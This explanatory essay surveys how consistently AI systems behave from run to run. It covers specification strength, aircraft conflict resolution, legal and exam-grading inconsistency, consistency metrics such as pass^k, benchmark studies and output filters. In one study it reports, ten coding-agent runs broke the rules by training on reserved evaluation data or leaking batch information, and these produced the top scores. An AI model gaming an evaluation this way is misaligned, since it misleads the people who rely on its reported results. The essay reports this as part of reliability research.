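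In *On the Refinement Calculus* (1988), Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner worked out when one program can safely replace another. One of their examples halves a number if it is divisible by 2 and divides it by 3 if it is divisible by 3. Given 6, the program may return 3 or 2. Their replacement halves the number whenever it can, so it always returns 3 when given 6. The replacement satisfies every specification that the first program does, because removing a possible output can't break a promise that held for all of them. Adding a possible output can break a promise, since a user who was promised 3 can't accept a program that may return 2.

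### Three strengths of claim

Nobody can make a promise that strong about most learned systems, so we distinguish it from weaker ones. Let Y be the output the system produces for x on a given run, and let ε be a small tolerated failure rate.

| Name | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Every-output claim | For every x, every output that the system could produce satisfies R(x, y) |
| Every-input claim | For every x, Pr[R(x, Y)] ≥ 1 − ε |
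| Average claim | Averaged over the inputs that arrive, Pr[R(x, Y)] ≥ 1 − ε |

Each claim implies the ones below it. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary can rarely satisfy the claim about every output on its own. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so other software has to restrict which outputs can take effect.

A system can satisfy the average claim and still get some inputs wrong every time. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them from people who have earned money in two countries. System P has a 1% chance of getting any given application wrong. System Q is always right about the ordinary applications and always wrong about the other 100. Each makes about 100 mistakes, so both satisfy the average claim with ε at 1%, but only P satisfies the every-input claim. An applicant whom P has wrongly refused can usually get the right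 answer from a fresh run, whereas Q repeats its errors on the same people, as a system with a fixed seed would.

Q's average accuracy also depends on who applies. If the share of people with income from two countries rises from 1% to 10%, its accuracy falls from 99% to 90%, even if the system doesn't change. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes the same weakness in safety engineering. Burton starts from a contract that must hold for every input within stated assumptions, concedes that nobody can prove this for a realistic system, and uses an average over the expected inputs instead. But for something as complex as driving, engineers never know the exact mix of inputs. Burton therefore mentions extra limits on how failures may be distributed, such as a maximum number of consecutive errors or equal error rates across classes of input. Requiring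 equal error rates would expose Q's weakness, provided that somebody had thought to treat income from two countries as a class.

Even the claim about every input offers less assurance when the same request is repeated. If each run independently has a 1% chance of failing, a request made 100 times has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

### Two aircraft at a crossing

In the benefits example, anyone can check each decision separately. That doesn't work when solutions interact, as they do in air traffic control.

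Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north, at the same level and both at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute). They will reach the crossing point of their tracks at the same moment. They must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

One solution is for A to climb 1,000 feet. Without any other change, the aircraft come within 5 miles of each other about 27 seconds before the crossing, so A has to finish the climb by then and stay at the new level until they are 5 miles apart again. Having B climb instead would work equally well.

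Another solution is to slow one aircraft early on, so that it is back at 480 knots before the crossing but running late. Let B be d miles behind schedule. When A is s miles past the crossing, B is s − d miles past it (a negative number means that B hasn't arrived yet). The tracks are at right angles, so Pythagoras gives the distance between the aircraft:

distance² = s² + (s − d)²

This is smallest when s = d/2, with A half of d beyond the crossing and B half of d short of it. The closest approach is then

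√(d²/4 + d²/4) = d/√2

A lag of 5 miles is therefore not enough, because the aircraft would pass about 3.5 miles apart. To keep them 5 miles apart, the lag d must be at least 5√2, or about 7.07 miles, which takes just over 53 seconds to fly. A delay of 54 seconds gives a lag of 7.2 miles and a closest approach of 5.09 miles. By symmetry, delaying A works just as well as delaying B.

So there are at least four acceptable solutions: either aircraft can climb, or either can be late. Combining them changes the result:

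| Aircraft A | Aircraft B | At the closest point |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Collision |
| 54 seconds late | No change | 5.09 miles apart |
| No change | 54 seconds late | 5.09 miles apart |
| 54 seconds late | 54 seconds late | Collision |
| Climbs 1,000 feet | No change | 1,000 feet apart |
| Climbs 1,000 feet | Climbs 1,000 feet | Collision |
| Climbs 1,000 feet | 54 seconds late | 5.09 miles and 1,000 feet apart |

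If both aircraft are 54 seconds late, they still reach the crossing at the same time. Their separation there depends on the difference between the two delays, so nobody can tell whether "delay B by 54 seconds" is safe without knowing what A is doing.

Independent variation is dangerous when systems must coordinate. Suppose aircraft A and B will collide unless exactly one of them is delayed, and a different system controls each. Each system picks "delay only A" or "delay only B" at random and carries out its own aircraft's part. Half the time they pick the same plan, and the aircraft avoid each other. The other half of the time, either both aircraft slow down or neither does, and they collide even though each system picked an acceptable plan. Two systems that always picked the same plan would be safe, and so would two varying systems if a rule gave one of them authority over both aircraft.

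The acceptable set therefore has to contain complete plans for all the aircraft involved. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a program along these lines, called Agent Mallard. It follows rules written with experts' help and is not a learned system, but it also has to choose among several workable solutions. When its simulation predicts that two aircraft will come too close, Mallard picks instructions for both, such as a climb for one and a descent for the other. It then simulates the whole airspace again, because moving an aircraft out of one conflict may create another with a third aircraft. The simulations include different winds, slow responses from pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. So far, the team has reported only walkthroughs with controllers and initial tests in simplified scenarios.

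### Two proofs of one theorem

Mathematical proofs are a much easier case. A program called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Suppose a language model proves a theorem by induction in one run and by contradiction in another, and the checker accepts both. If people only need to know that the theorem is true, either proof will do. Unlike the two delays, the proofs can't interfere with each other.

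Even a very unreliable model can be used to write proofs if a sound checker tests each one. If 99 out of 100 attempts contain a mistake, the checker rejects those 99, and any proof it accepts still satisfies the requirement.

Even with a proof checker, if someone writes down a slightly different theorem from the one they meant, every accepted proof will prove the wrong thing. Albarghouthi and others who work on verification argue that specification is harder than verification. Two accepted proofs may also differ greatly in how easily students can follow them, which matters to a teacher but which the checker doesn't test.

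### When the variation is itself the harm

In decisions about people, variation can be wrong even if every output is defensible. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) mentions a Virginia judge who settled a difficult child-custody case by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed the judge from office.

They then tested whether language models do something similar. They took 500 US appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one, summarised the facts and the best arguments on each side, and asked each of three models 20 times which party should win, with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only a different weighing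 of the arguments. These models are old now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the example shows why it isn't enough to check answers one at a time. Both answers would have met a requirement for sound legal reasoning, yet chance would still have decided which party lost.

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Schaus and Ronval used Gemini 3.8 Flash to mark handwritten mathematics papers from a Belgian entrance exam for engineering students. Human markers had already graded them. The model checked a picture of each answer against each criterion on a list, and ordinary software added up the points. To measure consistency, they had the model mark all 435 geometry papers four times.

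The average mark stayed between 15.09 and 15.18 out of 40, and 97% of the individual yes-or-no decisions were the same in all four runs. But each paper involved 28 such decisions, so the few that changed were spread across many students, and 51% of students got different total marks in different runs. Twenty-three students (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others. Their average mark was 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20.

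For a paper that close to the line, an examiner could probably defend either 19.5 or 20.5. A requirement that each mark be within one point of an expert's would then accept both, although one of them fails the student. Fairness needs a requirement that compares decisions. Write d(y) for the decision contained in an output, and x ≈ x′ for two cases that are alike in every respect that ought to matter. Then:

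if x ≈ x′, then d(y) = d(y′)

As in the aircraft example, only a combination of outputs can break this rule, although the aircraft had to be treated differently and the students have to be treated the same. The rule applies only to the decision. The grading system also writes each student a paragraph of feedback, which can vary between runs as long as it is correct.

A lottery between two equally qualified students for one remaining place can reasonably be said to treat them alike, because both face the same odds. This defence of random decisions is much weaker for a benefit or a pass mark, where a rule determines who qualifies and there is enough for everyone who does. Somebody who qualifies for a benefit is entitled to the money, and a 95% chance of receiving it is worth less.

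Comparing such a system with people is also complicated, because people can be inconsistent too. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) recounts that the campaign for sentencing guidelines in the United States began over 50 years ago with the complaint that sentences depended on the judge rather than the crime. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) matched similar bail cases heard by different judges and found that the judges made the same decision only about 50% to 60% of the time. Some of those differences may have been justified, since the cases were not identical, but a system that gave different decisions on 5% of identical cases might still be an improvement.

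Average rates don't show how often two decision-makers agree on individual cases. Auerbach and Sobel (2026) note in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that two judges who each grant asylum to half of their applicants might agree on every case, on half of them or on none. They argue that well-known studies of "refugee roulette" in US immigration courts inferred disagreement from differences in grant rates, without properly accounting for differences in the cases judges receive. Their analysis of applications from 2007 to 2014 found limited disparity between judges, consistent with substantial agreement. They could only put bounds on the agreement because each case went to one judge. An auditor can measure how often a model agrees with itself by running the same case repeatedly.

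A system that gives consistent outputs across repeated runs can still treat people unequally over a longer period. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that an upgrade within the same family of models shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. If a school marks half of its essays before such an upgrade and half after, two students with equally good essays could get quite different marks.

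### Colleagues, auditors and people who have to wait

Variation can also make a system hard to work with. Kent and colleagues report that air traffic controllers expect standard traffic flows and manoeuvres that look natural. Programs that search for the mathematically best solution often produce safe paths that look erratic to a controller. Systems trained by trial and error may issue many tiny changes in heading or speed, which is too much work for pilots. Even if all of these solutions keep the aircraft 5 miles apart, a controller who can't guess what the system will do next has to watch it more closely and may misjudge the instructions for neighbouring traffic. Mallard therefore chooses from a ranked list of standard manoeuvres, which makes the acceptable set smaller and the choice easier to predict.

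Auditors need to know why a system chose one solution when others were available. Mallard links every instruction to the condition that triggered it and the manoeuvre it belongs to. Dijkstra noted that variation can also mislead maintenance engineers, who might mistake an unrepeatable result for a fault. He left open whether programmers should remove the variation before a program went into use.

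Correct solutions can also differ in cost and delay. A customer-support agent may issue the correct refund after 20 seconds in one run, but in another search every document it can find and take 20 minutes. A proof that takes three days to find is as valid as one that takes three minutes, but the computing costs more. In the crossing example, a climb uses fuel and a delay takes time. If these differences matter, the requirement should limit them.

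### Who gets to define the outcome?

The outcome requirement has to include all of these interests, or a system can satisfy it and still harm people. For the aircraft, the complete plan would have to keep everyone apart, use manoeuvres that controllers recognise, leave a record of the reasons and stay within limits on fuel and delay. For the examination, marks would have to be accurate and equal papers would have to get equal results. Each added condition leaves fewer acceptable solutions. If the level above is occupied and neither airline will accept a delay of 54 seconds, there may be no acceptable plan, and then a condition other than separation has to be relaxed.

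People will disagree about what belongs in the definition of an acceptable solution. An employer who needs ten good candidates from a pool of 30 may not care which ten a system picks, but the 20 it rejects probably do. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) examines whether the same applications still advance when two AI agents, one evaluating for the employer and one arguing for the candidate, replace a single assessment.

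Some would dispute that uniformity is desirable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a labour market in which all firms screen applicants with the same model, and measures how many people get no job. Equal treatment by every employer is bad for an applicant whom the model underrates. Airlines might also object to uniformity in the crossing example. If the system always delays the eastbound aircraft, one airline may bear most of the delays, and alternating would be fairer.

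Lawyers similarly disagree about whether variation among judges is a flaw. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a hypothetical car-accident case that an earlier experiment had given to 61 US federal judges. They had to decide which state's law applied, which determined whether the injured passenger could recover $750,000 or only $250,000 for pain and suffering. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Measured by compliance with the written law, the model did far better. But Posner and Saran point out that some departures may not be errors. One of the two legal tests in the experiment leaves room for discretion, and legal realists hold that judges depart from formal rules for moral and practical reasons, which may help the law develop and keep public acceptance. *The Judge Variable* (2025) also challenges research that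 treats variation among judges as a flaw to be eliminated.

The realists have a point about hard cases, where a judge who departs from the usual result can give a reason that others can examine and challenge on appeal. That defence is hard to extend to a model that reaches opposite conclusions from the same text, because nothing about the case explains the difference. A public body that uses such a system should therefore count equal treatment as part of the outcome, and anyone who wants to leave it out should have to explain why to the people affected.

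## How consistent are current systems from run to run?

Researchers measure consistency by giving a system the same task several times and comparing the runs. Some compare outcomes, such as whether a customer received the right refund, while others compare the steps taken, such as which tools the system used and in what order. A consistency figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which the researchers compared.

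### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. A test that runs each task once would give both a score of about 90%. Only repeating the tasks would show the difference.

The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. Let p_t be the chance of success on task t, and T the number of tasks. If the attempts are independent, the figure for the whole test is

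pass^k = (1/T) Σ_t (p_t)^k

With eight attempts, agent A gets 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Agent B gets 0.90, because it passes the same 90% of tasks however often it tries them. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives a shortcut for independent runs by raising the single-run success rate to the power k. That works for one task, but not for an average over tasks of different difficulty. For agent B, it would give 0.43 instead of 0.90.

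The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is the right measure when somebody can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, while pass^k is right when every attempt takes effect.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency as

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half the runs succeed. Agent A's outcome consistency, C_out, is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and agent B's is 1. The score is easier to interpret when converted to the probability that two runs of the same task have the same result, which is (1 + C_out)/2. For agent A, that probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

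| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | almost 1 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

An agent that fails every task every time also has an outcome consistency of 1, so the figure is useful only alongside a success rate. Agent B is perfectly consistent, but like system Q in the benefits example, it fails on the same cases every time. People can manage this only if they can recognise those cases and give them to somebody else.

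In practice p_t is unknown, so researchers estimate it from a limited number of runs. If c out of m runs succeeded, an unbiased estimate of (p_t)^k is (c choose k) / (m choose k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 9 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, this gives 126/252, or 0.50. Calculating 0.9⁵ instead gives 0.59, and this method overestimates on average. Using few runs also inflates outcome consistency. With five runs per task, an agent whose success is a coin toss would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

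### Comparing the routes

To compare solutions, Rabanser and colleagues use trajectory consistency, where a trajectory is the sequence of actions in one run. They measure it in two ways:

C_freq = 1 − the average of JSD(P_i, P_j) over all pairs of runs

C_order = 1 − the average of d(a_i, a_j) / max(|a_i|, |a_j|) over all pairs of runs

P_i is the share of each type of action in run i. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two runs have identical shares and 1 when they have no type of action in common. In the formula for C_order, a_i is the list of actions in run i and |a_i| is its length. The edit distance, d, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other.

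Suppose a support agent looks up the account, then the order, and then issues a refund. On the next run it looks up the order, then the account, and issues the same refund. Both runs contain the same actions, so C_freq is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two replacements in a list of three, so C_order is only 1/3. The customer wouldn't notice the difference, but an auditor might if company policy requires the agent to check who the customer is before opening their order.

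### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser's team applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, and the team used 26 of the 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

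Each model attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero so that any differences between runs would come from sources other than sampling, such as the server's arithmetic. Users can't set the temperature on reasoning models, so the team ran those on the providers' default settings, and sampling may have caused some of the differences in their results.

Outcome consistency was low across the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. C_freq was substantially higher than C_order, which means the agents took similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

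The team also combined consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but this score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Stated confidence became noticeably more accurate, while consistency improved little.

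Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. The consistency formula may explain part of the result, since a weak model gets a perfect consistency score on every task it always fails.

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested each one with a single scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. They also warn that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in deployments that need a higher temperature for best accuracy.

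### Which differences change the result?

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined what varies between runs. Six models each ran each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times at temperature 1, producing 1,140 traces (run records). The simulated tools always returned the same reply to the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

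Agreement between runs on the sequence of tools averaged 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on the arguments, the details the agent gave to each tool, was only 0.69. The agents' final messages almost never matched word for word, even when the tool sequences were identical. When runs diverged, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time.

Only sequence consistency predicted success. When it was 0.90 or higher, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Agreement between arguments had no significant relation to success. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, because many of the differences were in details such as search wording or date format.

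That conclusion is probably too broad. The grading required a run to use all the necessary tools, so a run that skipped one both failed the task and reduced sequence consistency. Arguments mostly had to fit an expected pattern, so they could vary without penalty. Four of the 19 tasks were also deliberately vague, and vague tasks had less consistent sequences, so a consistent sequence may partly indicate a clear task. With so few tasks, a modest effect of arguments would have been easy to miss. The amount of a refund is also an argument, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in Rabanser's safety analysis of τ-bench.

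The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old by now, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The distinction between different solutions and different outcomes is still useful. Two searches that find the same contact differ only in the solution, while two refunds for different amounts differ in the outcome.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that the answer is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models and found 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task, and in 52 of them it was consistently wrong. The paper defines hard tasks as those with low average success, so we would expect many wrong answers, but a user could not have detected them by checking whether the runs agreed. Models that behaved inconsistently got the right answer at least once in 27 of 69 cases.

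### A steady score can hide unsteady results

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports repeated runs of software repair agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real programs. The agent writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works, so different fixes can pass. The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran the whole benchmark ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 runs.

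The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points from a single run, and some of those may be luck. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. For the model DeepSWE-preview with one of the scaffolds, it lowered the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% and left the standard deviation at 1.0 point.

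Results for individual tasks varied far more than the totals. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs, and 15.5% in all five. So about 37% of tasks were solved in some runs but not others, although the standard deviation of the total score was only 1.5 points. The total stays steady because new successes on some tasks offset new failures on others.

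In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test with customer-record software, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed exactly 480 of 555 tasks in each of two successive rounds, but 30 individual results changed. Fifteen tasks that had passed now failed, and 15 that had failed now passed, which can't be seen from the totals alone. These changes also tend to be concentrated in some tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the median task hardly varied, but of 24 tasks that succeeded at least once, only 12 succeeded every time.

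Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such switch to a small difference in wording. At temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B trying to fix a fault in the web software Django were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory and fixed the fault. The answers about Richard Feynman's birthplace were all correct despite a similar difference in wording, but here the difference changed the next action and eventually the outcome.

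Giving an agent more time doesn't necessarily make its runs reach similar results. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) had agents work on open-ended optimisation problems for hours to days. On one problem, eight runs from the same starting point ended with scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and the gaps remained after a lot of extra computing. When the team mapped the agents' programs by similarity, they found that most runs had kept refining one approach, so an early choice of solution had limited how good the outcome could get.

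### Fifty-two runs of the same job

Most studies run many tasks a few times each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, September 2026) instead repeats one task many times. An agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and tries to improve it. The researchers then score the improved program on a million flights that the agent never sees. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The starting program scored 0.7148.

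In one study, researchers paired three coding agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, keeping the data, instructions, budget and type of machine the same. Among runs that followed the rules, the average scores of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart. The standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, so running the same pairing again changed the score about as much as switching to another. If somebody compared two pairings that used the same model by running each three times, the weaker one would appear better in 28% to 44% of cases.

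The outcome still looks consistent if a company only wants a better program than the one it started with. All 302 runs that followed the rules improved on the starting program, though the weakest did so by only 0.0007. If the company had required a score of 0.74, roughly half the runs would have fallen short.

The other ten runs broke the rules. In five, the agents trained the program on data reserved for evaluation, and in the other five, they used information from the whole batch of flights to predict each one. These ten runs included the seven highest scores, and excluding them lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. The agents hadn't seen the hidden flights in any of the ten, so some of the improvement may have been real.

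This makes it risky to pick a program by its score alone. Someone who drew ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the highest scorer would get a rule-breaking program about one time in five. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka instead rejected the rule-breaking runs and kept the best of the rest. With three attempts, this raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single attempt, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings.

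Picking the best of three programs worked for two reasons. Only about 3% of runs broke the rules, so three attempts almost always left at least one acceptable program. Scoring errors were also about twenty times smaller than the differences between runs, so ranking the programs on the evaluation data gave nearly the same order as ranking them on the hidden flights. Picking a program this way requires only an accurate score for each one, but deciding which pairing of agent and model is better on average is much harder. The researchers estimate that it would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent for the differences they saw between agents on the same model.

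They worked out this policy after the runs had finished, so it needs a fresh test. It also depended on a thorough check: two programs traced how the code used the data, and people read every suspicious case. On flights from the following year, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain.

### The newest models

Several of these studies used models that are no longer among the best. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) is a more recent comparison, in which seven models attempted each of 100 programming tasks five times. Experienced engineers wrote the tasks, which were chosen because current models found them difficult. The graders gave partial credit and mostly checked what the finished program did, so different solutions could get full marks.

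| Model | Average score | Standard deviation within a task | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 13.6 points | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 7.3 points | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 16.9 points | 25 | 1 |

The gap in average score between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra was not statistically significant, but GPT-6 Astra's scores varied about half as much. Vrdoljak and colleagues recommend Claude Opus 5.5 to users who can check several attempts, and GPT-6 Astra to those who need a single attempt to be right. The second recommendation is doubtful, because a single run of Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks 26.6% of the time, against 23.4% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is better for users who need the same task to succeed every time.

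Of the seven models, Claude Fable 5.1's scores varied most from run to run on individual tasks, but its total score varied least. If tasks vary independently, averaging 100 of them reduces a standard deviation of 16.9 points to about 1.7. The model's total varied even less, by about 0.5 points, probably by luck.

The strongest models are much more consistent on tasks well within their ability. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that require long chains of requests to other software. For the strongest models, pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the success rate of an average run, while for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini it was 26.3 points below. Nearly every model could do most of the tasks at least once in five attempts, so the ranking mainly reflected how often they could repeat a success. Strong models can still vary a lot from run to run on other work. In *Scientific Coding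 with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1% when writing engineering simulations, though the test had only 17 tasks.

### Do systems vary most at the edge of their ability?

These results suggest that systems vary most on tasks they can only just do. This is partly arithmetic, because a pass-or-fail result with probability p of success has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when success or failure is certain. But we can't work out from this formula how many tasks have uncertain outcomes.

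Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) provide the best data on run-to-run consistency in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Ordinary software checked whether the right records had changed and nothing else had, so any route to the right result counted. This table lists nine of the models, and the remaining columns are numbers of tasks.

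| Model | Average success | Never passed | Mixed results | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 378 | 129 | 0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.4% | 274 | 233 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 222 | 215 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.2% | 153 | 340 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
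| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |

The weakest models have few tasks with mixed results because they nearly always fail. The number rises towards the middle of the table, as the hypothesis predicts, but it can differ widely between models with similar success rates. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both succeeded in just under 60% of runs, yet GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 129 tasks and Kimi-K3 on 408. GPT-6 Astra is a real counterpart of agent B, and Kimi-K3 of agent A. By Gupta's shortcut, GPT-6 Astra would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of passing a task 20 times in a row, but it did so on 231 of 507 tasks.

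Some of the variation in this experiment came from outside the agents. Another language model played the customer, and its wording changed from run to run, so the results mix non-determinism with sensitivity to wording. Technical errors also counted as failures. But all the models were tested with the same simulated customer, so changes in the customer's wording can't easily explain why GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ so much.

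Other studies agree in part. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications and the least on simple ones. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), replacing weaker models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut the number of inconsistent tasks from 21 or 22 to 7, and most of the remaining failures occurred on every run. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) also found less variation with a more capable model.

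Rabanser and colleagues expected consistency to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, but on GAIA's three levels it usually rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder. These results may still fit their hypothesis. A strong model may only just reach the edge of its ability at the hardest level, so its consistency would fall all the way, while a weak model may already be at that edge on the easiest level and become more consistent as failure became certain. Checking this would require each model's success rate at each level.

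The hypothesis is therefore right about where variation occurs, but it can't predict how much a particular system varies. GPT-6 Astra has a narrow band of uncertain tasks, while Kimi-K3 has a very wide one. Anyone choosing between them would have to run their own tasks repeatedly to measure the variation, and would need many more runs to show that failures are rare enough to support a safety claim.

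### Failures that look like successes

All these figures come from fairly tidy test environments. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added ordinary complications to tasks from a simulated set of everyday apps. For example, a friend emails to ask for a different password from the one the user chose, or an app returns an error that doesn't show whether a payment went through. With all the complications present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

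With the complications, the strongest models also became less consistent over four attempts, and retrying didn't make up for the losses. Without the complications, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 93% of tasks in a single attempt. With them, it succeeded at least once in four attempts on only 44%. An operator who measures pass^k in a test without them may therefore get a figure that is much too high for real use.

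*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) shows why tools meant to detect early that a run is going wrong can look better than they are. A predictor given only how difficult each task was for the agent, and nothing about the run itself, rated a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one up to 94.5% of the time. But it was no better than guessing when comparing two runs of the same task. Tools that used data from the run were also weak at separating good runs from bad ones in the early steps, though they improved later. An operator can use such predictions to decide which tasks to give to a person, but not to stop the one bad run in ten on a task that usually works.

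The end of a run can be just as misleading. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 67% of failed runs changed at least one record and then finished normally, with no error from the last tool. To catch those failures, a person or program has to check the records themselves, preferably before the change takes effect.

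## How do filters and voting stop unsafe outputs from taking effect?

An output filter is a separate component that checks, corrects, smooths or rejects an output before it takes effect. The learned system can still give different answers to the same input, because the filter only has to ensure that the output that takes effect on each run is acceptable. Engineers commonly use four kinds of filter.

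| Filter | Input | Operation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | A series of noisy detections | Combines them over time | A smoothed estimate | The same error lasts through many detections |
| Checker | One proposal | Tests it against a requirement | The proposal or a rejection | An unsafe proposal passes |
| Corrector | A proposed action and the current situation | Replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one | A safe action | The measurements or the model of the situation are wrong |
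| Monitor with a backup | The state of the whole system | Switches to a simpler controller near a limit | Commands from one of the two controllers | The switch comes too late, or the backup has no safe option |

### Smoothing over time

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a tracker in a camera system that detects other aircraft. The report is joint work by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss flight-software company. A neural network draws a box around anything in a picture that resembles an aircraft and attaches a confidence figure. It processes each picture separately, so it may detect a distant aircraft in one picture, miss it in the next and then detect it again.

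The tracker is conventional software that turns these boxes into tracks, ideally one for each real aircraft. It first subtracts the camera's own movement. If a box matches no existing track, the tracker starts a tentative one, which it doesn't yet report. If more boxes appear where they would be expected from the movement so far, it confirms the track and passes it to the pilot or the avoidance software. When the network misses the aircraft for a few pictures, the tracker extrapolates the track, and it deletes the track if no match comes for too long.

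Suppose a false box appears in some part of the sky in 1% of pictures, and the tracker needs three in a row to confirm a track. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given pictures in a row all contain the false box is one in a million. But some errors aren't independent. Cima and colleagues mention traffic cones that the network consistently detected as helicopters, and a cone that produces a false box in every picture will get a confirmed track. Requiring more boxes wouldn't prevent this, and it would delay warnings about real aircraft.

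In a 2021 report on a landing system, Daedalean and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, measured how long such errors last. The system's neural network estimates the aircraft's position from pictures of the runway. A Kalman filter then predicts the position from a model of the aircraft's movement and averages the prediction with the new estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In simulated approaches, the filter removed much of the noise and all the large outliers.

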